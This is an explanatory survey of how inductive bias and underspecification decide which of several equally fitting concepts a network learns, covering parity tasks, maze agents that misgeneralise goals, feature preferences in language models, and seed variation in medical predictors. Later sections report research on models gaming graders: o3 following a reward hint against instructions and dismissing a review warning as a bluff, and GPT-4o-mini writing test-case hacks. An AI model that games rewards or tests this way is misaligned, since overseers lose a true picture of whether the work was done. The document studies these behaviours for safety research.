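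Paren's features are parities. In a string of $d$ bits, the label depends on whether a hidden selection of half the positions contains an odd or even number of ones. Flipping any selected bit flips the label, so no bit is informative alone and the learner has to find the whole selection. Longer strings make the feature less available. Paren lowers the feature's predictivity by making it disagree with the label in a chosen share of examples.

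Specifying a parity over 18 bits takes at most 18 yes-or-no answers, one for whether each position counts, whereas listing 2,400 separate labels takes 2,400. Yet a small transformer trained on 2,400 labelled strings of this length got 99.3% of them right and only 53.7% of new strings, so it had largely memorised the labels. A learner that preferred the shortest description would have found the parity. With 16-bit strings and 8,000 examples, the same kind of transformer found the parity and labelled new strings perfectly, although memorising would have fitted those examples too. The parity is by far the shorter description in both cases, so description length cannot explain why the outcomes differ.

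Training length also matters. After 10,000 training steps on 18-bit strings, the transformer's accuracy on new strings was 75.7% with 8,000 examples and 50.1% with 80,000. It had not fit the larger set at all. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, accuracy with 80,000 examples rose to 100%. An experimenter who stopped at 10,000 steps might have concluded that the network could not represent the rule.

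Paren also put competing features in the same data. An 8-bit parity matched the label 85% of the time, and the length and predictivity of a second parity varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both the transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers, learned to use the more predictive feature in every case. The earlier results came from 256 and 3,200 examples, so the preference for the more available feature may disappear with more data. But more data help here because one feature is more predictive. They would not help the strawberry learner, whose two concepts fit the labels equally well at every sample size.

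A harder mixture had five short parities that matched the label 60% of the time and one longer parity that always matched it. Trained on 8,000 examples, both networks fitted about 99.9% of the data but mostly failed to use the longer parity once it reached ten bits. They must have memorised many of the examples, since the short parities alone could not have produced that accuracy. When Paren supplied new examples at every step, which made memorising impossible, the MLP improved and the transformer often got worse.

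Across the experiments, the transformer handled unreliable features better than the MLP did, while the MLP handled long features better. So neural networks do not all share a single simplicity bias. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, though, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and used different regularisation and a different learning rate.

Simplicity can also depend on how the answer is encoded. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on standard image collections either to pick a class, such as the digit 7, from a list of ten, or to output the number 7 itself. Accuracy was lower when the networks had to output the number, although the images and correct answers were the same. A smooth function can give each digit its own score, but a single numerical output has to jump between values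 when a 1 turns into a 7. Standard ReLU networks were less suited to this second task, and the networks that did best on it computed more complex functions.

### Changing the network while keeping the data

In the same paper, Teney and colleagues tested confounded features directly. They joined a handwritten digit and a small photograph in each training image, so that either half was enough to predict the label. An ordinary ReLU network used only the digits. On test images where only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing. The researchers then replaced ReLU with an activation function they had optimised for the photographs and left the data unchanged. This made the network rely more on the photographs, but with enough further training it went back to relying mainly on the digits.

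This is good evidence that the preference came from the design of the network, but it is not a way around the proof that confounded data cannot identify a concept. Teney and colleagues found an activation function that favoured photographs by using validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. Those images are distinguishing examples, and the information in them entered through the activation function instead of the training set.

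Teney and colleagues also asked where a bias towards simple functions does harm. In tabular data, a small change in the input, such as a different day of the week, may require a very different answer. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks often did worse than decision trees, but learned activation functions closed the gap. For ordinary image classification, a search for an activation function that started from ReLU found one very close to a function already in wide use. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers had tuned their networks to such tasks by trial and error. If so, networks often learn the intended concept from photographs partly because researchers kept the designs that did.

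The starting weights are another source of bias. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared four architectures: MLPs, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs (which process a sequence one item at a time). They prepared 430 models with meta-learning, which adjusts a network's starting weights and learning rates over many practice tasks until it can learn a new task from a few examples.

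One task had 16 objects, each with four features that took one of two values, such as red or blue and big or small. The network had to learn a rule from a few labelled objects. Labels for five different objects leave $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ ways to label the other eleven, so success depends heavily on the network's inductive bias. Networks that started from random weights reached 63.5% to 73.4% accuracy after 200 training steps, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects were encoded as pictures or as bits. Networks that started from meta-learned weights reached 82.3% to 85.8% after one step, with most of the difference between architectures gone.

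It returned when the practice tasks matched the test poorly. The accuracy below was measured on unfamiliar handwritten alphabets, where a network saw five examples of each of 20 characters and guessing would give 5%.

| Architecture | Random starting weights, 200 steps | Practice on all training alphabets | Practice on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
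| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

After narrow training, the convolutional network lost about 5 points and the transformer lost 34. Results were worse on a task with remainders, where networks trained to divide by numbers up to 20 failed badly on 21 to 40, and an LSTM produced curves resembling those it was trained on even though the new data clearly supported something else.

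These tasks show that the architecture alone doesn't determine which rule a network learns, because the same architecture can learn very different rules from different starting weights. They don't show which concept a network would learn in the strawberry room, because none of them tests one named concept against another.

### Agents that went for the yellow gem

Agents that learn from reward have biases of this kind too. Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent reliably went to the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

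Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and noticed that shrinking the pictures to the agent's resolution made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects and simplified the maze, which cut a training run from 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes and let them train more than 1,000 agents.

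The first hundred agents differed only in their random seeds. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. But when a green line replaced the red one, many chose the line and others chose the gem. Neither a preference for yellow nor a preference for lines can explain this change, since both lines have the same shape and neither is yellow.

The explanation is that an agent receives colour as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow object has high values in the red and green grids and zeros in the blue. During training, an agent could find the yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both, and the reward favoured none of these. To an agent that relies only on the green grid, a green line on a black background looks exactly like the line it trained on, and a red line is invisible.

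Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another hundred agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the two lines predicted whether it would take a yellow gem over a red line, but accounted for only 56% of the variation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently.

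Much of this behaviour therefore came from how the images encoded colour, not from colour being simpler than shape. The images stored yellow as high values in both the red and green channels, though a person sees it as a single colour. If they had stored hue as a single number, the tie between red and green would not have arisen.

In Brown and Young's more recent maze experiments, the order was reversed. Their agents generally followed shape more than colour, though this depended on the object they had trained on. An agent trained on a red cross went to crosses, while one trained on a red diamond went to red objects. Black was the weakest feature, probably because the maze walls were also black. Image classifiers are no more consistent. Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape over texture, but networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, mostly rely on texture.

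### The agent that followed the expert

In the maze experiments, the rival concepts were properties of an object. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case closer to the strawberry problem, in which the rival concept was "do what the expert does". An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. In some episodes an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent could learn the order by following it.

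At test time, the experimenters substituted a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it, navigating the obstacles well but losing more and more reward, and ended up with far less than random movement would have earned. When the experimenters instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, so the two failures are easy to tell apart.

The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle have detected the losses. But following the expert had never reduced its reward in training, so training put little pressure on it to learn to stop. The rules "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner if there is one" produced the same behavior in training whenever a partner was present. The expert's path was confounded with the right order, just as User2's press is with the strawberry.

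The agent may have learned to follow its partner because it was also trained, separately from the reward, to predict where the partner was. This prediction task didn't reward following, but it gave the agent an accurate representation of the partner's position, which would make the partner more "available" in Hermann and colleagues' sense. Shah and colleagues don't test this explanation, and retraining the agent without the prediction task would be a good way to do so.

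They also built a small grid world in which agents collected apples and avoided monsters. Shields protected the agents but earned no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in longer tests they kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. The short episodes did contain evidence that apples were rewarded and shields were not, but the mistake reduced reward too little for training to correct it, as with the mice that ran to the corner.

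### How far anyone can predict the choice

Shah and colleagues say that their account does not predict which goal an agent will learn, only that both are possible. Brown and Young try to go further with a model that predicts an agent's preferences from the objects it trained on.

Their model gives every colour and shape a value. Training on an object raises the values of its features, some faster than others, and also changes the values of features the network tends to confuse with them. The fitted model reproduces the odd result with the red objects. If all values start at zero, training on a red cross raises "cross" about twice as much as "red" (8.5 to 4.1 in the model's units), while training on a red diamond raises "red" more than "diamond" (4.9 to 3.9).

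With 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of the pairs where an agent had a clear preference. Accuracy was 79% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The model did almost as well on training histories held out from the fitting, and a version that used only the last stage of training did clearly worse.

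The forecast's numbers come from hundreds of agents with the same architecture in the same kind of maze, so mazes with red walls would presumably need new ones. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed, so the model cannot predict how often a second agent with the same history would choose differently. Results from the yellow-line agents suggest that this depends on how evenly matched the options are. Across seeds, most of these agents chose the gem over the red line, where one option had a clear advantage, but they split between red and green lines, where neither did.

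An easier forecast would use a decoder on the untrained network, a method that gave the right order for colour, shape and texture. It takes minutes and requires inputs in which the features vary separately, but the labeller doesn't have to provide distinguishing examples. However, a decoder finds only the features that the experimenter chooses to test. An experimenter who tested the maze agents only for "yellow" and "line" would have missed the red and green grids that many of the agents had learned to use.

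## What pretrained language models choose

Pretraining biases a language model before it gets any task labels. In terms of Bayes' theorem, it sets the prior odds. Developers train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and good predictions depend on topic, tone, language and much else. When the model then gets a few labelled reviews, it can already compute some rules easily but would have to build others from the new examples.

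Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) changed this bias deliberately in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. In their invented world, an AI dispatcher decides which of five ships to send on a trade route. One set of synthetic documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, each on 190 million tokens (pieces of words) from one of the two sets. This stage, called midtraining, comes between pretraining and training on tasks. Each copy then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit always favoured the same ship.

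On test cases where the two rules gave different answers, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit copy maximised profit 92% of the time. The ambiguous examples were of the same kind for both copies, so the difference must have come from the documents.

A little evidence overturned this bias. When 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the opposite rule, charter-following in the charter copy fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the profit copy fell from 92% to 46%. Yet the charter copy still endorsed the charter about as often as before in ordinary conversation, so asking a model which rule it follows can be a poor test. In a different model, the charter documents made a 34% difference after supervised training on ambiguous examples, but only an 8% difference after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from one seed per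 condition.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also found that such biases can fade. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, another on the same number about systems behaving badly, and a third on neither. After further training in reasoning, the copies still differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but they showed no consistent difference in most tests of conversation or in tests of agents.

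### Sentiment or topic

Researchers can also test which biases a model has after ordinary pretraining. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It used in-context learning, in which the labelled examples go into the model's prompt and its weights stay fixed. Each prompt had eight examples labelled "1" and eight labelled "0", and two features predicted the labels equally well. For instance, the texts labelled "1" might all be positive film reviews and those labelled "0" all negative restaurant reviews.

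Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3 on 1,200 cases where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, and averaged the results over three random sets of examples. One was Davinci, and the other was text-davinci-002, which had also been trained to follow instructions. Both are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as a demonstration of the method.

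On reviews, both versions generally followed sentiment rather than topic, length, punctuation, capital letters or the presence of a word such as "food". On online comments, neither version showed a clear tendency to follow toxicity rather than features such as the religion or race a comment mentioned.

Davinci and text-davinci-002 behaved differently on tasks with pairs of texts. One such task was natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the right answer was confounded with the source of the text (government documents or fiction), Davinci's predictions followed the source in 87.9% of test cases, compared with 28.7% for text-davinci-002. Similarly, on yes-or-no questions about a passage, Davinci tended to use surface features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 followed the answer to the question.

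Instruction training may explain the difference, perhaps because it included similar tasks. But the two versions also had different pretraining data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### Trying to change the model's choice

Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use a particular feature. They replaced the labels "1" and "0" with meaningful words such as "positive" and "negative", added an instruction, or added a short explanation after each example. For comparison, they replaced half of the 16 examples with ones that separated the two features. The first row of the table gives agreement with the intended feature before any of these changes, and the other rows give the difference from that baseline in percentage points. The "standard" feature is the one the dataset was made for, such as toxicity.

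| Change to the prompt | Davinci, towards standard feature | text-davinci-002, towards standard feature | Davinci, towards other feature | text-davinci-002, towards other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Distinguishing examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

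(The columns for the standard feature leave out the reviews, where both models already followed sentiment almost perfectly. This is why Davinci's two starting figures don't add up to 100%.)

The prompts in the last row had eight distinguishing examples, yet text-davinci-002's agreement with the less favoured feature rose only from 30.5% to 51.6%, which is about chance. Explanations raised it to 64.3% without any distinguishing examples. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a familiar task, which would explain why naming the task can help more than giving distinguishing examples.

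The effects varied widely between features, which the averages don't show. Meaningful label words raised text-davinci-002's use of the government-or-fiction feature from 28.7% to 95.5%, but lowered its use of sentence length by 4.5 percentage points. Instructions had almost no effect on Davinci, which had not been trained to follow them.

### The same examples in the prompt or in the weights

Fine-tuning, which updates the model's weights by training it further on the labelled examples, can produce a different choice from in-context learning on the same data. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on pairs of whole numbers below 100. A straight line divided the grid of possible pairs into two classes with meaningless names, "Baz" and "Rud". Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion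 parameters, got the same examples in the same order, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data.

Putting examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on them gave similar accuracy on new pairs but different mistakes. With examples in the prompt, the model leaned towards a rule about which number was larger, which corresponds to a line at 45 degrees. Its boundary was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60 degrees. The model also tended to repeat a label for pairs that shared a number with an earlier example. Fine-tuning also worked better for some angles than others, but it favoured 45 degrees less strongly.

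When the examples in the prompt alternated strictly between the two classes, the model gave every pair it was then asked to label the same label, the next one in the alternation. It did this even for pairs that had appeared in the prompt with the other label. "The labels alternate" fits such a prompt perfectly, so ordering the examples this way added a rival concept that is easy to overlook. Patterns that took longer to repeat had little or no effect.

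*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found more similarity between the two methods. On artificial languages with fixed grammar rules, their inductive biases were alike, but diverged as models learned the language better with both methods. In-context learning was more sensitive to which symbols the language used, even when the grammar didn't change, as we would expect if models had learned associations with those symbols in pretraining. The two papers used different tasks and measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but a model's choice from a prompt doesn't reliably predict its choice after fine-tuning.

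### Features that are easy to extract

Networks trained from scratch tend to use the more available of two equally predictive features. With a pretrained model, an experimenter can measure something similar to availability before fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) measures how many bits it takes to describe a feature's labels using a classifier trained to detect that feature. Fewer bits mean the feature is easier to extract.

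A further experiment used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, a small and very old model, to continue film reviews. The model was rewarded for writing positive text when the prompt contained a target feature and negative text when it did not. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the rival feature was the word "review" beside the rating. When the two features always appeared together in training, models did better on prompts that contained only one of them if the target was easier to extract than its rival.

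Adding training prompts with only the rival feature helped, but models needed more of them when the target was harder to extract. Models did well on prompts of this kind once they made up 1% of training in one task, 5% in the rating task and 50% in the task where the target was hardest to extract. The success at 50% probably overstates what the model learned. The correct response to a prompt with only the rival feature is negative text, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that this model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. It would then score well on these prompts without detecting the target.

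In 2026, researchers tested many more features on Qwen3-1.7B, a newer but still small model. They chose 37 features of a text and fine-tuned the model on pairs of them. For example, one class contained Spanish computer code and the other English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model classified by language. The researchers ran 1,326 of these contests between features and gave each feature a single strength, like a chess player's rating. When they left a pair out of the fitting, the strengths correctly predicted which feature would win in 92.4% of cases.

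The strongest features included the language of a passage and spelling with digits in place of letters. Lying, harmful advice and flattery of the user were among the weakest. In one test of emotional tone against lying, the model sorted a calmly worded passage by its tone, although every sentence in it was false, including the claim that underwater clockwork engines cause the tides. Someone who trains a lie detector on lies that happen to be emotional could therefore get a tone detector. Harmfulness was much stronger in a 27-billion-parameter model, but lying and flattery improved less.

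Assigning each feature a single strength doesn't explain every result. When one class had confident, cheerful passages and the other had hesitant, sad ones, the model learned mood. When the researchers paired confidence with sadness instead, it learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of training runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label. AI systems did most of the work of running the experiments. The researchers gave their overall story about an 80% chance of being right, but thought at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong.

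Larger models don't reliably avoid accidental patterns. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which share the same supervised fine-tuning data. All three learned unintended associations, such as leaving out the usual introductory sentence when a request contained "Write a Python function". The smallest model showed these associations most consistently, but the paper found no clear trend with size.

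The rival rules can also differ in breadth. Fine-tuning data made up of risky financial advice fits both "give bad financial advice" and "give bad advice", and models often generalise broadly, a result known as emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning-rate schedules, but none clearly reduced broad misalignment without raising training loss. They cite earlier evidence that the broad solution is easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one. They also found that a model's internal activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in how well-behaved its later answers were. The fine-tuning data could account for much of the rest.

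### An instruction and a hint about reward

For a language model, the closest equivalent of strawberries and button presses is "do what the instruction asks" and "do what the grader will reward". *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* separates the two with prompts in which a direct instruction calls for one answer and a hint about grading favors an odd number. The experimenters counted how often the model gave an odd number. They compared the released version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with versions from early and late in reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities.

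The late version followed the hint more often than either of the others, including when the experimenters reworded the instructions. It also decoded a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. It sometimes followed the hint after being told that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it. Warning it that a person would review its reasoning didn't completely stop it either, and it sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

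The experimenters describe their measurement as something like "what bias does the model have towards some interpretation", and how that bias changes during training. This is a more cautious claim than saying that training had given the model a desire for reward. The model often went through nearly every plausible reading of the prompt before answering.

The hint may be so conspicuous that the model assumes it is supposed to use it, but the meaning of the word for the reward seems to matter too. The model increasingly exploited the hint when the experimenters renamed the reward a "score" or a "grade", but didn't when they renamed it a "cost" or a "loss". These results don't rule out that the model reads the whole prompt as a puzzle about scoring.

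People also disagree about why the model would pursue reward. It might treat reward on the current task as its goal, or as a means to some later goal. One commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such an obvious trick because the trick would give it away. One of the experimenters replied that the model had little reason to hide anything, since nobody had yet trained it to appear well behaved. The experimenter added that nobody can currently tell the two motives apart in this model.

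The rise during training also has two possible explanations. If some training tasks rewarded answers that broke their instructions, the model had seen distinguishing examples and learned from them as it would from a labeller's regular mistakes. If instructions and rewards always agreed, the rise came from a change in bias. The toy prompts can't show which explanation is right because they test only the finished versions of the model.

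It is also unclear why the released o3 followed the hint less often. Safety training may have removed some of the tendency, or taught the model to recognise such tests. The experimenter who replied to the comment thinks recognition explains much of the difference, because o3 often discusses in its reasoning that it is being tested. They had not run an experiment to check this.

### Correct answers with the wrong reasoning

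A model can also become more inclined to cheat when every answer in its training data is acceptable. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special exception for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack. They told it to pass the tests even if that required a hack, and it hacked 28% of the time.

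They generated ten solutions to each problem, selected for honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks using another language model and manual checks. This left 146 examples. They then deleted the instruction that had encouraged hacking and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining prompts, reasoning and solutions.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more on new problems of the same kind than it had before fine-tuning. Training on honest solutions with the instruction left in place reduced hacking.

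The filter had judged the final programs, but the model also trained on the reasoning before them. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one example, the model planned to follow the tests where they conflicted with the problem, then wrote a correct function for finding the largest of three numbers. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to think about the tests without being asked. If pretraining had already given it a strong tendency to make its answers follow from its reasoning, thinking about the tests would naturally lead to more hacks.

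The effect might instead come from hacks that slipped past the filter, and the hand checks did find two or three. But the researchers saw the same effect in a multiple-choice version, where nobody had to judge whether an answer was a hack. The model might also have picked up subtle patterns in its own writing that carry a tendency from one copy of a model to another. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same data also made GPT-4o hack more. GPT-4.1, which hacked often to begin with, hacked less after the training, but still more than when the researchers left the instruction in.

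A third explanation is the way the examples were selected. If filtering mostly leaves problems where a hack would be awkward, talking about the tests may be the most hack-like thing a model can do on those problems, and training would reinforce it. Taking the best of ten attempts reduces this effect, because a problem that usually produced hacks could still contribute an honest solution. A good next experiment would be to fine-tune on the same programs with the reasoning removed. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the main cause.

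## How this relates to underspecification in machine learning

Engineers run into confounded concepts in ordinary products as well as in toy experiments. Typically, a model does well on held-out data but behaves in unwanted ways once deployed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, traced many such failures to what they called underspecification. The journal version (2022) defines a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, and calls it underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance.

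### Equally good predictors

Write $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of predictors that a learner can choose from, and $R_P(f)$ for the risk of a predictor $f$, which is its average loss on examples from the training distribution $P$. If a wrong label costs 1 and a right label costs nothing, the risk is simply the error rate. D'Amour and colleagues use $\mathcal{F}^*$ for the set of predictors whose risk is close to the lowest possible. They leave "close" open, but with an explicit tolerance $\epsilon$ the set is

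$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \epsilon \}.$$

When the intended concept $c$ and the process concept $p$ are perfectly confounded, $R_P(c) = R_P(p)$, so no tolerance can include one in $\mathcal{F}^*$ and exclude the other. If the labels contain no errors, both have zero risk, and both belong to $\mathcal{F}^*$ provided the learner can represent them.

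Two concepts that are nearly confounded can also both belong to $\mathcal{F}^*$. If one training example in a thousand is a windowsill strawberry, the rule "object from a strawberry farm" has a risk of 0.001. A single windowsill strawberry removes this rule from the version space, but the rule stays in $\mathcal{F}^*$ at any tolerance of 0.001 or more. An engineer with enough held-out data could exclude it by using a stricter tolerance.

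The statistician Leo Breiman had already named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models whose error on a dataset is within $\epsilon$ of a baseline model's. Predictive multiplicity exists when some model in the set disagrees with the baseline on at least one input. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) applies the idea to predicting who will reoffend, where two equally accurate models may give the same person different predictions. But counting disagreements on held-out data would find none between a model that learned "strawberry" and one that learned "button pressed".

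### Changing only the seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training the same pipeline several times with different random seeds. They checked that the resulting models had nearly the same held-out score, then compared them on stress tests, which measure behaviour that the held-out score doesn't. If the models differ on these tests, that behaviour depends on the random seed and the pipeline doesn't determine it.

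Some stress tests score a model separately on subgroups of the data, and others use data from a different distribution. A contrastive test makes one change to an input and checks what happens to the output. In the strawberry room, it would swap the real strawberry for a plastic one and leave everything else the same. User2 would accept the fake, so User2 shouldn't label this test. But an engineer who only wants to know whether the models disagree doesn't need labels.

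One of the experiments used 50 ResNet-50 networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of such networks would score between 75.7% and 76.1% on the standard test, but between 15% and 24% on the pixelated one. Chance variation with 50,000 test photographs has a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, so it can't explain the wider spread on the pixelated test.

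A network that did well on one kind of corrupted image didn't necessarily do well on another. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports a similar pattern in larger models pretrained on 300 million images, even though only the fine-tuning seed differed. These tests show that the networks had learned rules that differed in ways the standard test missed, but they don't show what those rules were.

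D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in random seed to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. A comparison of the two spreads gave $z = 2.47$ and $p = 0.007$, so if the seed mattered equally in both cases, a difference at least this large would appear in about 7 of every 1,000 such experiments.

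Another medical example, a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, is closer to the strawberry and the button. The records contain signals about the patient's body, such as blood-test results, and about the hospital's routine, such as when staff carry out the tests. Fifteen versions of the model scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the held-out data, on a scale from 0 to 100, yet they relied on test timing to different degrees. A version that relies heavily on timing could make wrong predictions if a ward changes its testing schedule, even if the patients stay the same.

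The same pattern appears in more recent systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model, built on a language model, with six random seeds. The share of words it got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings like its training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. Choosing the seed with the best held-out score would have meant choosing the one that did worst on Common Voice. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect them mainly through dropout and the order of the training examples. Turning dropout off removed only a small part of the variation the researchers measured between groups of speakers.

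Seed variation also makes it harder to tell whether one method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated such comparisons for medical imaging. For two methods A and B, they calculate the uncertainty in the difference between their scores as

$$SE^2 = SE_{\text{test}}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2,$$

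where $SE_{\text{test}}$ is the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of patients and each $\delta$ is the standard deviation between seeds. A larger test set shrinks only the first term. If each $\delta$ is 1 percentage point, the other two terms still leave an uncertainty of 1.4 points, so a lead of 1 point means very little. In the simulations, a method trained once needed a lead of more than 3 points. Sanchez and colleagues took their figure for $\delta$ from datasets with a few hundred cases and expect less variation in larger ones.

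### When the wrong concept scores better

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish structural failures from underspecified ones. In a structural failure, a predictor has to use the wrong feature to get the best score on the training distribution. One example is a skin-cancer classifier trained on photographs in which doctors had marked suspicious lesions with surgical ink. The ink helps predict the diagnosis, so a network that ignores it does worse on held-out photographs of the same kind. But a doctor who wants a second opinion gains nothing from a network that uses the ink to repeat an earlier doctor's judgment.

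When a failure results from underspecification, a predictor that uses the right features can score as well as any other. The pipeline returns a different predictor because the data lack cases where that predictor would score worse.

The strawberry room can produce either failure. Suppose User2 accepts a convincing plastic strawberry in a share $r$ of the training examples and makes no other mistakes. Then $R_P(c) = r$ and $R_P(p) = 0$, because the mistaken labels disagree only with the intended concept. The table uses a tolerance of 0.1%.

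| Regular errors in the labels | Held-out error of "strawberry" | Held-out error of "button pressed" | Is "strawberry" in $\mathcal{F}^*$? | Kind of failure if the learner follows the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | yes | underspecified |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0% | yes | underspecified at this tolerance |
| 1% | 1% | 0% | no | structural |

The middle row shows that the boundary depends on the tolerance. At an error rate of 0.01%, an engineer with 5,000 held-out examples would probably see no difference between the two concepts, while one with ten million would see a clear difference. Correcting all of User2's mistakes would turn the structural failure in the last row into the underspecified case in the first.

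An engineer whose model follows the wrong concept can tell these failures apart by building a second predictor that follows the right one and comparing the two on held-out data. If the second predictor scores worse, the wrong concept fits the labels better. If it scores equally well, both concepts fit the labels, and training produced a model that follows the wrong one.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, did something close to this with the records of 85,432 people treated for prostate cancer. They used models made up of many decision trees to predict whether each patient would be alive ten years after treatment. Some predictions looked odd to doctors, such as when the predicted chance of survival rose as the tumour's stage got worse and everything else stayed the same. The researchers surveyed five clinicians and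 identified nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never raise the predicted chance of survival. They then trained a second model that had to obey these constraints.

Both models scored 0.77 on a standard measure, meaning each gave a randomly chosen survivor a more favourable prediction than a randomly chosen non-survivor about 77% of the time. The odd predictions therefore didn't improve accuracy. More data of the same kind didn't make the models agree, either. As the training set grew from 100 to 8,000 patients, the gap between their predictions shrank at first and then levelled off above zero.

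Equal scores don't show that the clinicians were right about every feature. A bump in the survival curve could reflect something real about how doctors record a tumour's stage, and the held-out score gives no reason to prefer either model. Vallon and colleagues chose between them by asking clinicians, who knew things about cancer that could not be learned from the records.

A network can also fail by relying on one feature when others predict the training labels better. Such a failure is neither structural nor due to equally good alternatives. In one experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), a simple feature could predict 95% of the labels, while several more complicated features could each predict all of them. Even after a search over training settings, the networks relied only on the simple feature and got about 95% of the test cases right. When the researchers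 removed that feature, the same networks learned the complicated ones and scored 100%.

### When every seed agrees

Retraining with new seeds can reveal that a pipeline is underspecified, but it can't rule this out. In the examples above, the seed affected which predictor the pipeline returned. A pipeline with a strong enough bias will return the same concept every time, even if $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains many others.

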